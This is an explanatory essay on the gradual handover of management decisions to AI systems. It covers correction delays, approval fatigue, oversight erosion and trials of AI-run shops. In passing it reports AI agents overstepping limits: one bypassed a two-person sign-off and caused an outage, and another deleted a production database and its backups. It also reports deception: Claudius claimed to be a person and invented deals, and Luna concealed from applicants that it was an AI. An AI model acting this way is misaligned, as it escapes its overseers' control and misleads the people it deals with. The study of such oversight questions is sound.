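# Handing management decisions to AI systems step by step, and whether harms can be corrected early

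## What it means to hand over a decision and to correct a harm early

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting it make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person used to make. In companies, these decisions concern buying, pricing, scheduling, hiring and dismissal, and a system that makes them is an AI manager. Public bodies also delegate administrative decisions, such as those on benefit claims. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, notes that software in ride-hailing and logistics already allocates and sequences work and sets performance measures. The paper treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work, with someone accountable for the outcome.

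Organisations rarely hand over a whole job at once. A retail chain might let software suggest shifts for a year, then let it publish them, then connect it to the hiring budget. Supporters see this gradual pace as a safeguard, because a mistake should show up while it is still small. Critics think a mistake can stay hidden throughout, or be noticed only after the chain can no longer do without the software.

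The words "in effect to settle" matter because a manager can keep the final say over a decision but lose most of the influence over it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, from real authority, the actual influence over what people decide. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) takes this distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole and applies it to AI. On this account, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers still sign off on the decisions. For example, if a store manager chooses among three rotas that all have the same people working on Sunday night, the choice doesn't affect who works that night.

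### Four levels of delegation

Take a supermarket branch with forty staff, where the manager has always written the weekly rota. The branch can bring in a scheduling system at any of four levels.

1. The system advises. It drafts a rota, and the manager uses it, alters it or ignores it.
2. The system decides subject to approval. Its rota takes effect when the manager presses a button.
3. The system decides unless vetoed. Its rota goes out on Thursday at noon unless the manager has objected by then.
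4. The system decides alone. The rota goes out, and the manager may or may not hear about it.

The largest practical change comes in the step from approval to veto, because the AI's decisions then take effect unless the manager objects. If she is off sick, a rota that would previously have waited for her approval goes ahead without it.

This is a shortened version of a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Advice covers levels 2 to 4, from offering a full set of options to suggesting a single one. Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. At levels 7 to 10 the computer acts alone, and the levels differ only in whether it tells the human always, on request, when it chooses to, or never.

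In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) reprints the scale and criticizes it. He thinks good design can offer a lot of both human control and automation, whereas a single line between them suggests that more of one must mean less of the other. The rota example partly supports this. A system that fills every shift by itself, but lets the manager set a minimum rest period and shows her each breach, may leave her with more control than one that sends her forty separate changes to approve on a busy morning. The four levels still record who has to act before a decision takes effect, but they are a poor measure of how much the manager knows.

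Two organisations influence the system's level of autonomy. The designer builds and trains the system, and the deployer (here the supermarket chain) uses it to make decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a deliberate design choice, separate from capability. For example, a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assigns a similar choice to the deployer and ties it to how much accountability the deployer will accept.

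In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the deployer has set up the system, not only on the underlying model. In one case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The same model could not have done this with narrower permissions. The sample includes only failures that became public, so it cannot show how common any kind of failure is.

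### Correction as a loop

Suppose the chain tells the scheduling system to reduce wage costs, and the system starts giving the same eight people a late shift followed by an early one. To correct this, someone has to notice the harm, and someone with authority has to judge it serious. The branch then has to stop it and repair what it can, perhaps with back pay or an apology. The process is a loop because the manager then checks the next rota to see whether the fix worked.

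Three stretches of time separate the first bad rota from the stop.

- Detection delay runs from the first harmful decision until someone recognises the harm as a pattern. One tired cashier complaining in week two does not end it. It ends when somebody lines up the resignations and sees that they come from the same eight people.
- Decision delay runs from that recognition until those in charge decide to stop or change the system.
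- Removal time is what the branch then needs to carry out the decision and have the work done another way, including finding a person who can still write a rota for forty people.

Against these stands the correction window, the period during which stopping or changing the system still costs less than living with the harm. It opens with the first harmful decision, and it can close as dependence on the system grows. A harm is corrected early only if

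detection delay + decision delay + removal time < correction window.

If the pattern takes ten weeks to surface, the area manager takes three weeks to act and the branch takes two weeks to go back to hand-written rotas, the correction takes fifteen weeks in total. That fits within a window of twenty weeks but not one of twelve.

Reports of real incidents rarely give all three figures, but one from OpenAI comes close. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The paper divides the time slightly differently, into action to flag, flag to review, and review to mitigation. A person was therefore looking at the flag no more than 18 minutes after the behaviour. Detection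 as defined above ended at some point after the review began, because an unread flag does not count as recognition. Most of the time went on the 2.5 hours that followed, which covered finishing the review, deciding and stopping the run. The paper does not break this period down further.

The steps need not happen in order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and adds that automatic limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem. A rule blocking any shift that starts less than eleven hours after the last one ended would have protected the eight employees without any detection, if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

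The inequality does not cover repair. Stopping the source of a harm may leave its earlier consequences in place, and how much the deployer can undo depends on the kind of decision. Shneiderman gives the example of flash crashes, in which trading algorithms lost billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers can often use good logs to repair the damage afterwards. At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. People cannot respond that quickly, so a safeguard has to act before the deletion.

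### Wiener's bottle factory

The argument from delay is much older than current AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in the journal *Science* in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* describes an imaginary bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The machinery follows its program and makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt, and the owner learns only then that production should have stopped six months earlier.

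Wiener gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. The plant makes 100,000 bottles a day at a cost of ten cents each. Its customers stop ordering on 1 January, when the owner has $1.2 million in cash. The line keeps running because the owner asked for output, and each day costs $10,000. After 120 days the money is gone and stopping the line no longer saves the business, so the correction window is 120 days. An owner who could borrow enough to keep the line running until day 180 would have 18 million unsold bottles and $600,000 of debt.

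| Case (all times in days) | Detection delay | Decision delay | Removal time | Total | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner learns after six months | 180 | 14 | 10 | 204 | 120 | Too late |
| Owner counts the stock every month | 30 | 14 | 10 | 54 | 120 | In time, $540,000 lost |
| Monthly count, divided board, long supply contracts | 30 | 60 | 40 | 130 | 120 | Too late |
| Monthly count, plant runs 2.5 times as fast | 30 | 14 | 10 | 54 | 48 | Too late |

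With a monthly stock count, the owner corrects the harm in time but still loses $540,000, so an early correction can still be expensive. The same count doesn't help an owner whose board argues for two months. In the faster plant, people react as quickly as before, but the machine uses up the cash in 48 days, so supervision that used to be adequate no longer is. Wiener thought a chief cause of danger was that people and machines operate on different time scales and don't work together well.

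He drew two points about feedback from examples of this kind. The first is that being able to stop a machine is useless if we don't know that it should be stopped. The bottle factory's owner, for example, had a working off switch throughout. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the body does not report its own position. With a machine that outpaces us, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

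Wiener's second point is that people may not understand a machine until after it has done damage. He allowed that they might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but this could happen long after the machine had finished its task, too late for criticism to change the outcome.

Neither point depends on the machine being cleverer than its owner. Wiener also held that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations, which the computer scientist Arthur Samuel denied in a reply the same year, but the bottle factory goes bankrupt whichever of them was right. The example leaves out how hard most managerial harms are to count. Resignations, for instance, come in one at a time, each with its own plausible explanation, so they are harder to recognize as a problem than bottles piling up in a yard.

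### What control requires

Control takes more than an off switch, as the bottle factory shows. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose defining it more broadly, as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway. They shorten this to setting and getting goals, and list four requirements.

The organisation must be able to set goals and change them. For example, a chain that told its AI system to minimise wages must be able to change that goal once good staff start leaving.

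It also needs a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each of these can happen too late, and the failures that Chin and colleagues describe match these three delays fairly well. Sensing fails when a manager relies on lagging indicators, such as last quarter's staff turnover. Decision-making fails through paralysis, and intervention fails when the right action comes at the wrong time.

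Requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, means having enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings produce. That capacity includes speed. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which will not keep a room warm however powerful the heater. A manager who checks rotas on Fridays is in a similar position if the AI system revises them every hour.

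Finally, each part's goals must fit the goals of the whole. A scheduling system that cuts wage costs by exhausting the staff meets its own target but harms the chain's goals.

On this account, control comes in degrees and depends on who has it and over what. A delivery company that does not steer its trucks is still in control if the parcels arrive. Similarly, a supermarket chain can remain in control of its staffing after handing over every rota, and it can lose control even while a manager still signs each one. Chin and colleagues add that nobody ever has absolute control, because goals, loops and capacity can all fall short. Their definition leaves "plausibly" and "reliably" to be judged in context, so it is hard to say exactly when control has been lost. But it directs attention to whether the chain still gets what it wants, which a count of approvals would not do.

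### Two claims about gradual handover

The case for going gradually is that it offers many chances to correct. Each step exposes only a little to the system's errors, and the old way of working stays in use for comparison. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives this a simple mathematical form. What the organisation does is a weighted average,

executed decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation,

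where the reference comes from an independently validated process and α runs from 0 (no delegation) to 1 (full delegation). Say the system wants 12 people on the tills on Saturday and the manager's tested method gives 16. With α at 0.25 the branch schedules 15. If the system is wrong, the shop is one cashier short instead of four, and the manager's method is still there to fall back on. The formula suits quantities better than yes-or-no decisions, since nobody can dismiss a quarter of an employee, though a deployer can get a similar effect by giving the system a quarter of the branches.

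The opposing claim is that gradual handover progressively removes the means of correction. Pistillo and colleagues argue this about AI companies that are passing their own research to AI agents, and they describe three ways in which oversight weakens. Human reviewers increasingly see only what other AI systems have filtered for them. The volume and speed of the work lead reviewers either to approve it without close checking or to delegate the reviewing too. And as the delegated tasks become more abstract, people lose sight of which goals the agents are pursuing, and why. The first two problems would apply in a supermarket much as they do in an AI laboratory, but the third depends more on the setting. Small steps may also make harms harder to detect, because customers who notice when four cashiers are missing on a Saturday may not notice when one is.

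Both sides can accept the same inequality but disagree about how its terms change as α rises. On the first view, the delays stay short because each change is limited and people who know the old method are still around to judge the new one. On the second, every step lengthens the delays and shortens the window, so an organisation could pass every earlier check and still find at the last one that fifteen weeks is too long.

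## How authority passes to the system one step at a time

A supermarket branch can hand control of its staff rota to an AI system without anyone deciding to do so. In January the manager checks every line of the system's draft. By June she has found little to change, so she checks only the weekends, and by October she presses the approval button on her phone between deliveries. Head office then suggests sending the rota out every Thursday unless she objects. In a sense this would only remove a formality, because she stopped influencing most of the rota months earlier.

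Real authority moved to the system first here, and formal authority followed. People are under pressure to let this happen because a good record makes checking look pointless, checking takes time and becomes tiring, the number of decisions grows, and competitors may be checking less.

### When it pays to stop checking

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how one party can hold the right to make decisions (formal authority) while another effectively controls them (real authority). They had human organisations in mind, such as boards that approve whatever the executives propose. In the model, a principal (here the manager) has the right to choose among several projects. An agent (here the scheduling system) investigates them and recommends one. At the start, neither knows what any project is worth.

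The principal becomes informed with probability E, which rises with her effort, and the agent becomes informed with probability e. With probability a, their interests coincide, meaning that the agent's favourite project is also the best for her. In the simplest version, her best project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth nothing to her when their interests differ.

An informed principal picks her own best project. An uninformed one approves whatever the agent recommends, because some of the projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is the sensible thing to do. Her expected payoff is

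E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B,

minus the cost of becoming informed. The first term covers the cases in which she knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers those in which she doesn't, but the agent does and happens to want what she wants.

When B = 1 and e = 1, the system always knows what each option is worth, and the payoffs before the cost of checking are as follows.

| | Interests nearly always coincide (a = 0.95) | Interests often differ (a = 0.6) |
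|---|---|---|
| Manager usually informed (E = 0.9) | 0.995 | 0.96 |
| Manager rarely informed (E = 0.1) | 0.955 | 0.64 |

While the system's aims stay close to hers, with a at 0.95, she loses only 0.04 when E is cut from 0.9 to 0.1. If their aims later diverge and a falls to 0.6, she loses 0.32 from the same cut.

Now suppose the extra checking takes time worth 0.06 per rota. Cutting back then leaves her 0.02 better off at a = 0.95 and 0.26 worse off at a = 0.6. The break-even point is a = 0.925, so a small drift down from 0.95 is enough to make cutting back a bad decision.

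More generally, the principal in the model keeps checking until the marginal cost of checking equals (1 − e·a)·B. A good record raises her estimate of a, which lowers the value of checking, and other demands on her time raise the marginal cost. Even if she responds correctly to both, she may end up rarely checking.

The model's weak point is that it treats *a* as known. A real manager has to estimate it from the record, which is less informative than it seems. If one rota in twenty were bad, a manager would still see fifty good ones in a row about one time in thirteen. The value of *a* can also change while the software stays the same, for example when the students on the late shift go back to university and parents of small children replace them.

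Once she checks fewer rotas, she may not notice that the system has become less accurate. When the system gets 95% of rotas right (a = 0.95) and she checks 90% of them (E = 0.9), she finds 4.5 bad rotas in every hundred it produces. When it gets 60% right (a = 0.6) and she checks 10% (E = 0.1), she finds four. She makes slightly fewer corrections, although the system is now eight times as likely to get a rota wrong. She could detect the problem by dividing the number of bad rotas she finds by the number she checks, which gives 5% before and 40% now, but with one rota a week she now checks only about five a year.

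In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior may gain by loosening control, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. This argument does not carry over well to software. A scheduling system computes the rota whether or not anyone overrules it, so a manager who loosens control over it mostly saves her own time.

### More decisions, less time for each

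The manager can also lose influence without trusting the system any more. Say she has three hours a week for checking and each decision takes her five minutes, so she can check 36. If the system makes 40 decisions a week, she covers 90% of them. The chain then lets it handle shift swaps, holiday requests and overtime as well, and it makes 360 a week. Her three hours now cover 10%. Aghion and Tirole describe a version of this, in which a superior with more subordinates finds it harder to stay informed about each one.

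They also consider urgency. When a project loses value with every day of delay, the principal investigates for less time, and if she trusts the agent enough she approves at once. Finding cover for a baker who calls in sick at five in the morning is more urgent than writing a rota due in a week, so the decision about cover is likely to pass to the system earlier.

Moving from approval to veto may also discourage the manager from correcting small errors. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who can overrule a project only after it has started, and only at a cost, so she intervenes only when the loss is larger than that cost. The manager is in the same position after Thursday noon. Withdrawing a published rota means ringing forty people, some of whom have already arranged childcare, so she may leave alone a mediocre rota that she would have corrected on Wednesday.

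### Approval fatigue

People who approve things all day get bored, unlike the principal in the model. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve.

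A careful reader would also accept 93% of requests if that many were fine, so the 93% acceptance rate alone does not prove inattention. A test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has responded by changing what people approve. In Plan Mode, the user approves a whole plan before the work starts instead of each action, though Anthropic says the user can still step in along the way. Auto mode goes further and passes most approvals to a second AI model, which blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person has to look.

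In Anthropic's tests, the second model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic considers this a large improvement for users who had switched off permission requests, but arguably worse for anyone who was reading each one carefully. It advises against simply replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

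In August 2026, auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues for the mode on the grounds that checking every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. It also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

Each step in this history is reasonable. Frequent requests tired people out, so they caught little, and it made sense to give the job to software that caught more. But the designer made the last change by altering a default, so a deployer that leaves the settings alone can move to a higher level of delegation without discussing it.

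### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives figures on how delegation grows with experience. It was published before the default changed, and it draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, stopping it partway through about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

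On a pessimistic reading, oversight lapsed. People approved actions in advance less often, and at Anthropic they also stepped in less often. Companies using the programming interface show a similar pattern. There was some sign of human involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

Anthropic favours the other reading, in which experienced users target their oversight better. They stop approving every small action, watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months that interventions fell. If the agent was doing better work, a sensible principal in Aghion and Tirole's model would have checked less. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate is not an independent measure.

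The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer attention than it first appears. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users had what they needed and wanted to continue on their own. Once users stop approving each action, interrupting is also the main way they can still intervene, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if attention stayed the same. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user and may have been unusual from the start.

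A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions and finds that each user message sets off around ten actions on average. At that rate, interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption per 110 actions. That could be enough if the interruptions come at the right moments, but neither study counts the harmful actions that nobody stopped, so they don't show whether it is.

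The same study offers some support for the favourable reading. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Those who knew the subject best delegated more, with the system taking about twelve actions per message for them and five for novices. Lack of expertise therefore doesn't seem to be why people hand over work.

Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic counts this as a safeguard, and it probably is one. But the most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches Claude had drawn up. As with the three rotas for Sunday night, the person chooses among options the system wrote, but here the system also decides when to offer them.

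It is uncertain how much of this applies to management, but the coding data show that people loosen control gradually, even when the product starts them on step-by-step approval. Over about three months, the longest uninterrupted turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no sharp jumps when new models came out. This suggests that habit and trust matter as well as capability.

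But a programmer can run the code, see whether it works and discard it before it affects anyone else, whereas nobody can test a dismissal this way. Anthropic itself says that the shift towards watching and intervening may be slower, or take a different form, where checking the output requires as much expertise as producing it. The split between planning and execution is also less reassuring in a shop. Deciding to have two fewer people on Saturdays is planning and choosing who loses the shift is execution, but the choice of who is what matters to the person who was counting on the money.

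### Which decisions firms have handed over

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The survey covered 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

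Among European firms, 69% use software to give instructions (including allocating shifts and tasks), 67% use it to monitor workers, and only 35% use it to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% of firms use software to reward good performance and 14% use it to punish poor performance. Except in the United States, where every type is common, firms seem to start with decisions that do less damage when they go wrong. The OECD mentions regulation and attitudes at work as possible reasons.

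The survey is less informative about how much authority the software has. Its definition covers tools that automate a task fully or partly, and even tools that only collect data about workers. A spreadsheet that drafts shifts and a system that publishes them before any manager sees them could both count. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, concludes that most current systems assist managers or make proposals for them to approve. In the terms used here, most firms are at the advice or approval step.

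Their comparison of surveys also shows that estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend heavily on what the survey asks. One survey of European firms finds that only 14.5% use it, while two surveys of workers find that it affects 42.3% and 51.3% of them. The OECD's 79% comes from the broadest wording. None of these surveys can show whether the person who formally approves a decision still has much influence over it.

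In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and more autonomy, which is the opposite of losing authority. Yet 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. A manager who can't follow the logic can still approve a decision, but is poorly placed to overrule it. De Micheli and colleagues also report that firms with more of these tools plan larger increases in their use. This fits the idea that one step leads to the next, though it may only mean that some firms are more inclined to use software.

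More recent polls suggest that some firms have gone further, but they are weak evidence. The Wisconsin accountants' institute WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) relays a survey in which 65% of American hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before a person sees them. If so, software makes these rejections alone, while people keep the more visible job of choosing among the remaining applicants. *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* is based on a poll of 1,000 managers at larger American companies, which the website ResumeTemplates.com commissioned in July 2026. The poll included only managers who already used AI at work, so its headline figure is weak evidence about managers in general.

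### Does competition punish the firm that reviews?

All the causes so far could operate in a firm with no rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that competition makes the handover nearly unavoidable. Firms that let AI guide their decisions move faster and spend less, so those that refuse fall behind. AI-run operations then set a pace that only more AI can match, and keeping people in charge of each decision puts a firm at an immediate disadvantage. Authority passes to AI, without anyone intending to surrender it, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. They extend the argument to armed forces and whole economies, but the argument about firms can be examined separately.

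The claim rests on reasoning, without data on firms that kept reviewing. The model's payoffs allow a rough test with two hypothetical chains that use the same scheduling system. One keeps its managers informed (E = 0.9) and has an extra 0.06 deducted from its payoff per rota, and the other doesn't (E = 0.1). While a is 0.95, the reviewing chain earns 0.935 per rota and the other earns 0.955. At one rota a week, the reviewing chain is 2.08 behind after two years.

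Then *a* falls to 0.6 for both of them. The reviewing chain now gains 0.26 on its rival every week and catches up in eight weeks. Whether it ends up ahead depends on how quickly the rival notices and starts checking again. A rival that does so within eight weeks has done better by not reviewing. One that takes fifteen weeks, like the branch in the earlier example, loses 3.9 and falls behind. If the fall comes only after four years, however, the rival has built up a lead of 4.16 and stays ahead even if it takes fifteen weeks.

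The argument that competition pushes firms to drop human review is strongest where failures are rare and late. A firm that keeps review pays every week for protection it may not need for years, and if its margins are thin, it may go out of business first. Review also puts a firm at a disadvantage where speed decides who gets the sale. A retailer that waits for a person to approve each price change will lose customers to one that reprices every few minutes. The pressure is weaker for rotas, which come out once a week whoever writes them, and for dismissals, where it is hard to see how acting faster gives a firm an advantage over its rivals.

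A firm gains from reviewing the system's decisions when errors are frequent or expensive and the firm itself bears the cost. The gain is especially large when many rivals use the same system, because they are likely to make the same mistake at the same time, and the firm that caught it can serve their customers. A firm can also check selectively. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who gain a reputation for intervening only in important matters, and a chain that checks one decision in ten can choose the ones that would do the most damage. Hendrycks and colleagues give little weight to selective checking.

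The evidence suggests that competition pushes firms to delegate decisions to AI, but that they can resist. Anthropic found that people gave its agent less freedom than it could have handled, which would be surprising if competition forced everyone to delegate as much as the agent could handle. In the OECD survey, firms with none of these tools most often cited the tools' high cost as the reason, and outside the United States the second most common reason was staff resistance.

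Review is hardest when the harm falls on somebody else. When screening software rejects a good applicant, the firm rarely finds out and still fills the post. The applicant bears most of the loss, so the firm leaves that loss out of B, and checking looks like pure expense. Competition then favours firms that don't check, however bad the software is, unless the law requires every firm to check. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions, but De Micheli and colleagues find that the detailed rights to human oversight, explanation and review apply only to platform work, such as driving or delivering for an app.

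## What AI systems decided when put in charge of shops and companies

Since 2025, AI companies have put language models in charge of vending machines, a boutique, a café and several small online businesses. These few trials show more about what the software decides than surveys do, which can count the firms that use software to manage people but reveal little about its decisions. The sums are small, and most of the companies were looking for failures, so the errors are unusually easy to trace.

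### How an AI manager works

An AI manager is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions the model can't take by itself, such as paying an invoice. Suppose a supplier emails a shop to say candle prices are going up. The software gives the model the email, the shop's standing instructions ("make a profit"), recent messages and any stored notes that look relevant. The model writes an order for sixty candles. The software then places the order, charges the company card and passes the confirmation back to the model, which writes the next step.

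Bigger systems divide the work among several agents. Andon Labs, the San Francisco start-up behind most of these trials, uses a lead agent as a kind of chief executive, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). People do the physical work, such as unpacking boxes and opening the door in the morning. A budget limits what the system can spend, but it doesn't stop the system from wrongly rejecting a job applicant.

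Memory is one of several points in this cycle where errors can enter. The model works only from the text it is given, so a policy it wrote in March affects a decision in June only if the software finds the policy and includes it. When the software doesn't, people say the model forgot, although the file may still exist.

An AI manager can also lack facts that are obvious to anyone in the room. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the AI manager Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

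### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, called Claudius, started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. The main problems were that it made false statements and that employees could manipulate it. It invented business deals and said that it was a person wearing a blue blazer, and employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid.

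The model receives both customers' messages and the owner's instructions as text, and has to judge from the wording who is entitled to what. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, journalists exploited this by persuading the agent to give away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

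Anthropic described Claudius as "close to success" after the first month, a description the journalist Al-Sibai found hard to reconcile with the results. The second phase partly supports Anthropic's view. The company upgraded the model, gave it customer records, inventory tools and payment links, and expanded to New York and London. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that revenue rose and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although Anthropic still recorded worrying naivety about contracts, security threats and impostors. Because the model and the tools changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the stronger model alone. An inventory tool that shows what each item cost would help even a weak model stop selling at a loss, though it wouldn't help the model detect impostors.

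### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. The company signed a three-year lease and made Luna, an AI system that runs on Claude, the manager. It gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock (mostly books, candles, prints and games), set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card.

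Luna made most of these decisions alone, which is the fourth level of delegation. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days in, mentions dozens of decisions a day. That week Luna had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell artists' work on consignment and changed the staff schedule, all without human approval. It referred broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertainties about strategy to "the Board", apparently the people at Andon Labs. The post is weak evidence of how little people intervened, since it is Luna's own account. But people asked to approve dozens of small orders a day would probably have developed the same approval fatigue as Claude Code's users.

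Andon Labs remains the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said it would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. Luna wrote in a post that if the store fails, the failure is Luna's, but Andon Labs would be left with the lease. Other firms may not take on these responsibilities, and there is already a proposal in Delaware for a legal form for AI-run companies.

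Some of the early mistakes were harmless. Luna bought 1,000 toilet bowl covers when the staff bathroom needed only one, and displayed the rest in the shop. It chose a painter in Afghanistan for the storefront, probably because a location menu was in alphabetical order. It couldn't reproduce its own logo, so the moon face on the merchandise and the mural came out slightly different every time.

Other failures disrupted the running of the shop. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. According to Metodo Viral, one agreed to work the afternoon, so the gap lasted less than a day. An outage in June did more harm. Two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. They noticed the problem at once, but the shop had no other way to take their money because nobody had authorised the employee on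 duty to accept cash or cards. The visitors then spent about two weeks dealing with emails, failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

Luna's hiring decisions are harder to assess, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, and its stated reason was that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing". One of the founders told Good Morning America that Luna had turned down an applicant for lack of retail experience, which may have been a sound decision.

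The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *TIME*. Not all of the $38,814 drop is a trading loss, because a new shop has to buy stock and decorate. But the shop had made no profit by August, and making a profit was the only goal Andon Labs had given Luna.

### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee, the first such case that it knew of. The dismissal seems to have happened in July. In Andon Labs' own account, people played a much larger part than in the headlines, which gave the impression that the system had acted alone. *TIME* ran the exclusive, Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) went further. The full title of the OECD's AI-generated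 incident record, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), even blames the dismissal for the shop's losses, though there is no evidence that it caused them.

Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. According to a Japanese summary on TechFeed, Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. It gave some warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action under the handbook, which was no longer in its working memory.

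Eventually someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning. It decided on dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff replied that they had already spoken to the worker several times in person, without result. People at the company reviewed the decision, and one of them had to deliver it because Luna thought it best to do so in conversation, Pirate Wires (2026) reports.

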